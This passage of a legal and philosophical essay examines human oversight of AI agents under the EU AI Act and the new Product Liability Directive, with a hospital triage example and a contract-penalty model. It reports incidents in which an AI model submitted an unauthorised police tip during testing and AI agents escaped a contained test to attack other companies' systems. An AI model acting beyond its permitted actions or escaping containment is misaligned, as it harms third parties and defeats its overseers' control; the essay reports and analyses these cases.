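Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a company could appear to practise anticipatory oversight by writing an agenda, scheduling inspections and filing the results, without controlling its agents. They reply that an agenda that gives reasons differs visibly from a form filled in for a regulator, and that real inspection looks for patterns over time. They add that the person in charge remains answerable even if the oversight was a sham. They concede that all this makes the illusion of control easier to spot but does not prevent it.

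The last part of their reply could put the blame on the wrong person. Suppose a company names a junior employee as the "owner" of an agent, gives her an agenda that its lawyers wrote and leaves her no time to read the record. If she remains answerable despite the sham, people may turn to her first and look no further. She would have what Gaube and colleagues call the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm. Baum and colleagues accept that an employer's policies can shape what a person is able to write into her agenda. This implies that the people who wrote those policies should have to answer too, but Baum and colleagues have not worked out their theory for cases where an institution is in charge of an agent.

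Another objection concerns moral luck, where people are judged partly for things that depend on chance. Two researchers might write the same agenda with equal care, but only one might receive a strange request that the agenda does not cover. Baum and colleagues answer that both are answerable for what their agents do. Luck affects whether a researcher has a harm to explain and whether her explanation is a justification, an excuse or neither, but it does not make a reasonable agenda negligent.

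That is right in principle, but whoever judges her will know the outcome. "Do not submit forms" seems obvious after the Philadelphia tip. A fair judge would ask what a careful person would have written in early July. Anthropic's staff had already listed several other ways the model could affect real websites, which makes the omission harder to excuse than it would be for someone who had never used an agent. Saving dated versions of an agenda would help show what the person had thought of before the harm.

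The work also takes time. Baum and colleagues admit that a person without support will fail at it even with good software, and they want employers to treat time for inspection as a requirement they cannot cut. If the agent saves the researcher two hours a day and she needs half an hour to read the record and revise the agenda, she still gains time. But if her work changes so often that she needs two hours, she gains none and will be tempted to skip the inspection to save time.

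Inspection also demands attention, which people watching an automated system tend to lose. Reading a log is less tiring than watching a road, because the reader can choose when to do it and stop when tired. But someone still has to read the records. Uber had recordings of its test drivers and rarely watched them, and Anthropic had a transcript of what its model sent to the police. Baum and colleagues leave open, for future experiments, how well inspection works as the number of actions grows and when the reader stops noticing things.

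Their most demanding conclusion is that organisations should wait to use agents in high-risk settings if anticipatory oversight is necessary there and the software cannot yet support it. They judge from the evidence on working agents that the software does not currently meet their requirements in any substantial sense. People can dispute both premises. The claim that anticipatory oversight is necessary rests on a philosophical argument, not on a trial that compared it with, say, holding every irreversible action for approval. The evidence of what agents can do comes mainly from one study, in a field where systems change within months. Still, the incidents of summer 2026 do not suggest that the problem has gone away, and an employer that wants to use an agent for recruitment is better placed than its applicants to show that the agent is under control.

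Article 14(3) of the AI Act requires measures that fit the circumstances, so Baum and colleagues think the legality of using such an agent too early depends on the case.

### How the proposal fits Article 14

Article 14 requires effective oversight of high-risk agents even if no one can follow each action. Baum and colleagues match their software requirements to most of the five abilities in Article 14(4).

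| Ability in Article 14(4) | What the agent's software must provide |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | A record that people can read against the agenda, including patterns over time |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | No counterpart |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | An agenda that contains reasons, so that the overseer can see what the agent was responding to |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Quick revision of the agenda, and triggers that hand a case back to a person |
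| (e) Intervene or stop the system safely | The same, with technical barriers that can halt the agent |

The missing counterpart to (b) matters because an overseer who inspects an agent's work will often read a summary written by software. If the summary is usually accurate, she has good reason to stop opening the messages behind it, and her organisation would have to test whether she still does.

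Ability (d) is harder to provide than the table suggests. It applies "in any particular situation", but a person who writes instructions in advance influences every situation without deciding any of them. Baum and Laux similarly explain that neither anticipatory oversight nor later review can make a person causally necessary for a particular outcome. Only someone who can intervene before an action takes effect can be causally necessary for it. The triggers are therefore essential to complying with Article 14, since without them the overseer could change only later decisions. If no trigger ever led the agent to ask her, she would lack ability (d) in practice.

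Stopping an agent safely is also harder than stopping a ranking tool. If the researcher halts her agent halfway through arranging a conference, some speakers will have invitations and others won't. A safe stop would at least have to leave her a list of the commitments the agent had already made.

### Agents that work together

Article 14 applies only if the agent counts as high-risk. A company might try to avoid Article 14 by splitting the work among several agents. One agent could collect CVs, another could summarise them, and a third could propose interview dates for the candidates with the best summaries. Each task is minor and might qualify for an exemption on its own.

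According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a chain of AI agents as a single system if its combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas says the individual parts of the chain then lose their exemptions under Article 6(3).

This closes the loophole for a company that sells the whole chain. It is less clear who the provider is if an employer buys agents from three firms and links them itself. If none of the firms intended the combination, the employer could be the provider of a system it thought it was only using.

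The rule covers only chains intended for a high-risk purpose. Neither an agent that manages a researcher's letters nor a model that practises on random websites is high-risk merely because it could do harm. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026), misuse that a provider can reasonably foresee is not in itself part of a system's intended purpose. However, providers often advertise agents as able to do almost any office task, and such general claims can make an agent high-risk.

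### Tests inside a company

Both July incidents happened during a company's own testing, which the AI Act largely does not regulate. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

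Article 2(6) would probably not have helped either company, since both develop models to sell. Article 2(8) is harder to apply. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025, so the tests came after its release, though Anthropic might argue that it was using the model to develop a later one. Although a live police website is part of the real world, a model that invents tasks on random pages does not fit the Act's definition of real-world testing well. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, meant to collect data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

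OpenAI meant to run its test in isolation, and the Act does not settle whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world test when the agents get out. Article 2(8) was written for tests that stay contained, and it would be odd if a company could keep the exclusion because its containment had failed.

The answer would make little difference to the human oversight the Act requires. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and neither incident involved one. The Act requires qualified people to oversee real-world tests of the high-risk uses in Annex III, and it must be possible to disregard or reverse the system's output. The Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models require providers to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but not to assign anyone to watch an agent. The Act would not have applied to the Philadelphia tip unless someone had used the model's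 output in the EU.

### When instructions turn a deployer into a provider

Anticipatory oversight relies on the people who use an agent to shape its behaviour before it acts. But under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so a deployer that writes detailed instructions might become a provider without meaning to.

The clearest case is a change of purpose, such as when an employer uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. A few sentences of instructions can be enough to make this change, without any code.

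If the agent was already a high-risk recruitment system, the instructions may amount to a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the purpose the provider assessed. An employer that chooses which vacancies the agent handles is probably just using it. Removing the trigger that sends doubtful rejections to a person may be a substantial modification, because the provider may have relied on that trigger to comply with Article 14. Baum and colleagues do not settle where the threshold lies, because lawyers do not yet agree on it.

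Uncertainty about when a deployer becomes a provider could discourage deployers from supervising their agents closely. A deployer that never changes an agent's default instructions runs little risk of becoming a provider, but the risk grows if it inspects the record every week and revises the instructions. Providers could reduce the problem by assessing in advance a range of instructions that deployers may safely use. A deployer could then tighten a limit or add a trigger without wondering whether it had taken over the provider's legal duties.

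### Who met the conditions

No one had causal power over the Philadelphia tip at the moment the model sent it, but the people at Anthropic who set up the process had that power beforehand. They also had epistemic access to the general risk, as their list of prohibited actions shows, but not to the particular page. From 18 July they could have learned the rest from the transcript, and nothing suggests that fatigue or pressure prevented them from reading it over the following weeks. They therefore met the conditions for responsibility, both for running the test without a limit on forms and for not checking it sooner. The police could have removed the tip but did not know that a machine had written it.

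If California's allegations are true, managers at OpenAI met the conditions more fully, because earlier losses of control had shown them what could happen and their own researchers had recommended closer monitoring. No court has tested OpenAI's defence, and the public evidence does not show which managers knew what.

The AI Act's oversight rules would not have required a person to be in charge in either case. If the same agents had been ranking job applicants for a European employer after December 2027, the provider would have had to build in ways to monitor and stop them. The employer would have had to assign someone with the training, authority and support to do this. It would also have had to suspend the agents if it had reason to think they posed a risk.

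## Who pays: the withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the new Product Liability Directive

If an AI system harms someone and its provider or deployer has broken the AI Act, the authorities can fine that organisation, but the injured person receives none of the money and has no right to compensation under the Act. In some cases she can demand an explanation, and she can always complain to the national authority. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026), in *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, point out that the authority does not have to investigate her complaint or even reply.

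To get compensation, a person harmed by an AI system has to use laws other than the AI Act, mostly national ones. They usually have to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused their loss. That is difficult if nobody can explain why the software did what it did and the best evidence is on the provider's computers. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives to help people in this position. The new Product Liability Directive became law, but the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive.

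### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The withdrawn proposal would have left each country to decide what counts as fault and which losses to compensate. It would only have made fault and causation easier to prove. The last version, the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), adapted the text to the final AI Act.

Under the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, someone who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed her could have asked the provider or deployer for evidence. If they refused, she could have asked a court to order them to hand it over, even before suing anyone, as long as her claim was plausible. If she then sued and the defendant disobeyed an order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had broken the duty that the evidence concerned. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) gives the example of a company that flies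 delivery drones without following the instructions for use.

The proposal would also have made causation easier to prove. In a claim about AI, someone's fault affects the system's output, and the output causes the loss. The injured person would still have had to prove the fault and show that the output caused her loss, but the court would have presumed the link between the fault and the output if it was reasonably likely. If a provider had trained its ranking software on unrepresentative data, and an applicant could show that her low ranking cost her a job, she would not have had to explain how the data lowered her ranking. The provider could have rebutted the presumption by proving that the data made no difference to her ranking.

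One fault on the list was failing to design a high-risk system so that people could oversee it effectively, as Article 14 of the AI Act requires. But the presumption was hard to apply to this fault. A missing override button prevents people from correcting a wrong ranking but does not make the ranking wrong, so a court might have found that the fault had not influenced the output. The list of deployers' faults included ignoring the instructions and failing to monitor the system, but not assigning an untrained overseer, although breaches of other duties could also count as faults.

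The proposal had a larger gap for cases of human oversight. According to its introduction, it did not need to cover harm that followed from a person's own assessment when the AI had only given information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such harm can be traced to the person, so causation is no harder to prove than without AI. This would probably have excluded OQ if a bank employee actually assessed her application.

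Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) criticises this exclusion because people may follow advice without examining it. It suggests that courts could have borrowed from the SCHUFA ruling to narrow the gap, by holding that harm did not really come from a human assessment if a score largely shaped that assessment.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on it. It confirmed the withdrawal that July (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that member states would have applied the rules differently.

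In 2022 the Commission had used the same concern to argue for the directive, warning that without it businesses would face 27 different liability regimes. Both arguments have some merit, because common rules of proof would have helped victims everywhere, but countries would still have defined fault differently.

The Commission announced the withdrawal shortly after the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Tiemo Wölken, a German member of the European Parliament, sued the Commission for documents that might show whether the two were connected. According to the article on Verfassungsblog, the proposal was already in difficulty before the summit.

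Some members of the Parliament called the proposal unnecessary and premature. The law firm Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back* argues that ordinary civil law and the updated rules on defective products should be enough. Axel Voss, who led work on the proposal in Parliament, accused the Commission of a "Wild West approach" that benefits only large technology companies, according to the law firm Wiggin. Reed Smith's argument is fairly strong for physical injuries but weak for a person who loses a job because of a biased ranking, since the product rules do not cover her loss. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim that the proposal would have made easier.

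The debate resumed after AI agents attacked other companies' systems in summer 2026. In September, four members of the Parliament, including Voss, called for a new AI Liability Act that would cover even unforeseen harms (Báo Mới, *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI*). According to the same report, the proposal faces two obstacles: the EU has only just updated its product rules, and the Commission is trying to simplify technology law. In October, the Commission defended withdrawing the AI Liability Directive (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). A Green member replied, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

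### Software as a product

Under a 1985 EU law, manufacturers must compensate people injured by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not at fault. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces that law and will soon expressly apply the same rule to software, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. The directive treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

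Member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive originally covered products that reached the market after that date, and the old law covered those sold before it, so neither covered a product first sold on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by moving the start to "after 8 December". If a country misses the deadline, an injured person cannot rely on the directive against a private manufacturer, but may be able to sue the state for the delay.

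A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker of Matthias's robot dog would therefore probably have to compensate the child the dog ran into, even though nobody could have predicted that the dog would gallop.

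Under the new Product Liability Directive, a warning cannot make an unsafe product safe. The manufacturer must also expect reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the directive gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. Providers of AI systems often rely on a person to catch errors. If tired people will predictably miss them, an instruction to check every result may not protect the provider from liability.

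Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence is not available if the defect came from software under their control, including an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. A manufacturer that can still send updates still controls the product. Another organisation that substantially modifies the product and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as the manufacturer of the modified version.

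The manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, regardless of what the company itself knew. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product. The defence could leave part of Matthias's gap open, since a provider might argue that no test could have revealed what its system would learn. The injured person could reply that the defect was the decision to sell a system that could learn something dangerous. The directive's text partly supports this reply, but courts will have to decide how far the defence extends.

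### Proof, and harm with several causes

The injured person must still prove the defect, her damage and the link between them. If her claim is plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present it in an understandable form. The court must also make certain presumptions, which the manufacturer may rebut.

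| What has happened or what she can show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer does not disclose the evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
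| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of how the AI works, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The second row could connect the directive to the AI Act. If a high-risk system gives overseers no effective way to correct a dangerous output, it breaks Article 14, so a court could presume it was defective. She would still have to prove the breach, which is hard while nobody has settled what "effective" means.

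When a defect and another person's mistake together cause harm, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person, even if the mistake was serious. Courts may reduce that liability only if the injured person, or someone they are responsible for, was also at fault. The Benavides verdict, by contrast, held Tesla responsible for only its own share of the victims' losses. Under the EU rule, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe bystanders the whole amount and could then try to recover part of it from the driver.

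The rule limits how far an overseer can act as a moral crumple zone. A manufacturer may still publicly blame the operator for not noticing the problem, but in court this does not reduce the compensation it owes the victim.

### Losses the directive leaves out

Under the new Product Liability Directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of data they do not use for work.

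| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery drone falls on someone's car | Yes | Property damage |
| An AI agent deletes someone's family photographs | Yes, unless she can restore them free of charge | Loss of private data |
| Ranking software rejects a woman because of her gender | No | Discrimination alone does not count |
| A wrong credit score costs someone a loan | No | Purely financial loss |
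| A benefits office reclaims €19,200 from an honest mother | No | Purely financial loss |
| AI agents break into a company's systems | No | The victim is a company |

Most high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, are more likely to deprive people of money or opportunities than to injure them. So the new directive does least for many of the people the AI Act's oversight rules are meant to protect.

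They can still bring other claims. In discrimination cases, once the claimant establishes a preliminary case, the defendant must prove that it did not discriminate. They can also seek compensation for breaches of the GDPR, which requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply. But a rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked her or that it ranked men higher.

The directive also does not apply to deployers unless they made or substantially modified the product. National law still governs claims against other deployers.

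### A nurse approves a wrong triage result

Suppose a hospital buys a newly designed AI triage device in 2029, when both the new product liability rules and the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. A 58-year-old woman arrives at the emergency department with nausea and an aching jaw. The device classes her as non-urgent, a nurse approves the result, and the patient waits four hours. She was having a heart attack, and the delay leaves her with permanent damage and losses of €200,000.

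**The manufacturer.** One wrong result does not prove that the device is defective, because even a good device misses some heart attacks. The patient asks the court to order the manufacturer to disclose its test results, which show that the device missed 4% of heart attacks in men and 12% in women. She argues that the device is less safe than women are entitled to expect. Delayed treatment is a typical result of such a defect, so if the court finds the device defective, it should presume that the defect caused the damage that earlier treatment would have prevented. The nurse's approval of the result does not reduce what the manufacturer owes.

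**The hospital.** The hospital used the device but did not make it, so the patient has to rely on national law. Hospitals generally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work. The hospital may also have been at fault itself, for example by giving the nurse 80 patients in one shift or never telling her that the device was worse at recognising heart attacks in women. According to Verfassungsblog, courts can use the AI Act's duties as a benchmark when judging fault under national law. A breach of Article 26 would therefore help the patient. The withdrawn directive would probably not have helped her here, because the nurse's assessment came between the device's output and the delay.

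**The nurse.** Whether the patient can sue the nurse depends on the country, but employment law usually protects employees from most of the cost. In France, an employee who stays within the limits of her task is generally not liable to the victim. In Germany, the patient can sue the nurse, but her employer must cover the cost if she was only slightly negligent. She and the employer share the cost for ordinary negligence, and she usually pays most or all of it for gross negligence. Dutch employers can normally recover the money from an employee only if she acted deliberately or with conscious recklessness. Special rules often apply to public hospital staff.

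The patient can claim from everyone who is liable, but she receives her €200,000 only once. If the manufacturer pays, it may be able to recover a share from the hospital, depending on national law. If a court assigns 30% of the fault to the hospital, the hospital pays €60,000 and the manufacturer bears the other €140,000. A nurse who made a small mistake pays nothing.

If the manufacturer is bankrupt, the patient depends on the hospital for compensation. If neither the hospital nor the nurse was at fault, the patient may get nothing, though the directive allows states to set up compensation funds for such cases.

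This protection is only financial. The nurse could still lose her job, face professional discipline or, in some countries, be prosecuted for causing an injury through negligence. Vasquez faced consequences of this kind, while Uber settled with the victim's family. A settlement could also leave the patient without an explanation of why the device misjudged her.

### A model of penalties that keep oversight real

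Damages law applies only after a harm, but a contract can also give a firm a reason to keep its human oversight effective beforehand. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models how large a penalty courts would enforce for this purpose. The firm that sells the work pays the penalty, not the individual overseer.

A client who buys an audit that AI produced and a person supposedly checked cannot see whether that person could have caught an error. A firm with capable overseers can show that it has them by promising to pay a large sum if the audit is wrong, since a firm without them would have to pay too often. The sum must be large enough to deter firms without capable overseers from making the same promise, but small enough for the firm to afford and a court to enforce.

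| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *v* | The client's loss if the work fails |
| *θ* | The probability that the client can prove a failure, before allowing for shared AI models |
| *s* | How far that probability falls because the producer and the checker rely on the same AI model |
| *ℓ* | The most the firm can pay, as a multiple of *v* |
| *m* | The most that people expect courts to enforce, as a multiple of *v* |

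The promise works only if *ℓ* and *m* are both at least 1 / (*θ*(1 − *s*)), where Bauer writes *s* as the product of two quantities. Suppose the loss is €100,000, *θ* is 0.85 and *s* is 0.4. The client can prove 0.85 × 0.6 = 51% of failures, so the firm must promise about €196,000 for the expected payment to equal the loss. If courts enforce only the actual loss, the enforceable payment is too small and the client learns nothing from the promise.

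Since a 2015 Supreme Court judgment, English courts have enforced a penalty above the actual loss unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that keeping human oversight effective could be such an interest, but that a court will recognise it only if a promise of the expected size could work in that case. Courts' decisions then depend on what the market expects, and the market's expectations depend on what courts decide:

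next *m* = 1 + *λF*(*m*)

Here *F*(*m*) is the share of cases in which a multiple of *m* is large enough, and *λ* is the most that courts will add to the actual loss. For England Bauer sets *λ* at 3, so the highest multiple is 4. If firms and clients first expect courts to enforce twice the loss, that is enough in 46% of cases. The expected multiple then rises to 1 + 3 × 0.46 = 2.38, then to 3.12, 3.98 and finally 4. If they start at 1.5, that is enough in only 1% of cases, and the expected multiple falls to 1.03 and then to 1. The tipping point between these two outcomes is a starting multiple of 1.77.

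In the model, the same law can settle into either of two stable states, one in which large promises work and one in which none do. A shock can move it from the first to the second. In January 2026 some insurance policies began to exclude harm from generative AI, which reduced what firms could afford to promise. If the multiple of the actual loss that firms can afford to promise falls from 5 to 1.5 for three or more periods, courts in the model end up enforcing only the actual loss, even after the insurance returns. If the drop lasts one period, the law recovers.

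The model's most important assumption is that courts would treat effective human oversight as a legitimate interest, and Bauer knows of no case that has tested this. If a court ruled against it, English courts would award only actual losses, as US courts do in the model. Courts in the model either enforce the whole penalty or reduce it to the actual loss. The multiple of 4 comes from a single English dispute about interest on a loan, and Bauer chose the spread of cases instead of measuring it. A computer has checked part of the proof, including why the law does not recover by itself, but this does not make the numbers realistic. Firms might also avoid the problem by writing the promise as a price reduction, which English penalty rules may not cover.

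The model leaves out an overseer's wages, attention and fear of blame, so it cannot show how severely an employer should punish her. But its condition about what the firm can afford suggests that a similar promise from an employee would have little credibility. If she has savings of €20,000 and the loss is €100,000, she can pay at most 0.2 times the loss, far less than the 1.96 times in the example. Only the organisation can make a credible promise, and it also controls her workload and training.

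### Whether courts have divided responsibility this way

The Benavides jury divided fault between a manufacturer and a driver who was not its employee. American cases about lawyers who filed invented citations come closer to dividing responsibility between an organisation and the people who review AI output. In Lacey v. State Farm (2025), a retired judge appointed by the court ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000 and declined to penalise the individual lawyers. In Johnson v. Dunn (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and publicly reprimanded them, but did not penalise their firm because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the misuse of AI.

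These decisions fit the view that responsibility depends on what each party could have done. But they punished lawyers, who have a personal duty to check what they sign, for misconduct in court. They did not address how to divide an injured patient's compensation between a hospital and the nurse it had assigned to check a device.

The new directive will make some future decisions easier to find, because member states must publish final appeal judgments on claims under it and the Commission must collect them in a public database. A dispute between a hospital and its nurse would fall under national law and might not appear in the database.

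### Which conditions the nurse met

The nurse had causal power if she could move the patient up the queue. Her epistemic access depends on what she could observe. She knew enough to question the result if the patient was in front of her and described symptoms that a trained nurse should recognise, but probably not if she worked from a list of scores in another room. Her self-control depends on the shift, since seeing 80 patients in a row might have exhausted her. She could therefore be fully responsible or hardly responsible at all, but the patient's claim against the manufacturer would be the same.

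People at the manufacturer met the conditions if they had seen that the device missed three times as many heart attacks in women and sold it unchanged. Hospital managers met them if they knew about the workload and could have reduced it. But the law can compensate the patient even when nobody deserves blame. The manufacturer has to pay for a defect even if nobody there could reasonably have been expected to find it, unless it can prove that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed it.

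The AI Act classes emergency triage systems as high-risk. Article 14 would require the manufacturer to enable the nurse to override the device and understand its limits, including its weakness with women. Article 26 would require the hospital to train and support her and to keep the device's logs. If either organisation failed to do this, that failure would help prove the patient's claim and excuse the nurse.
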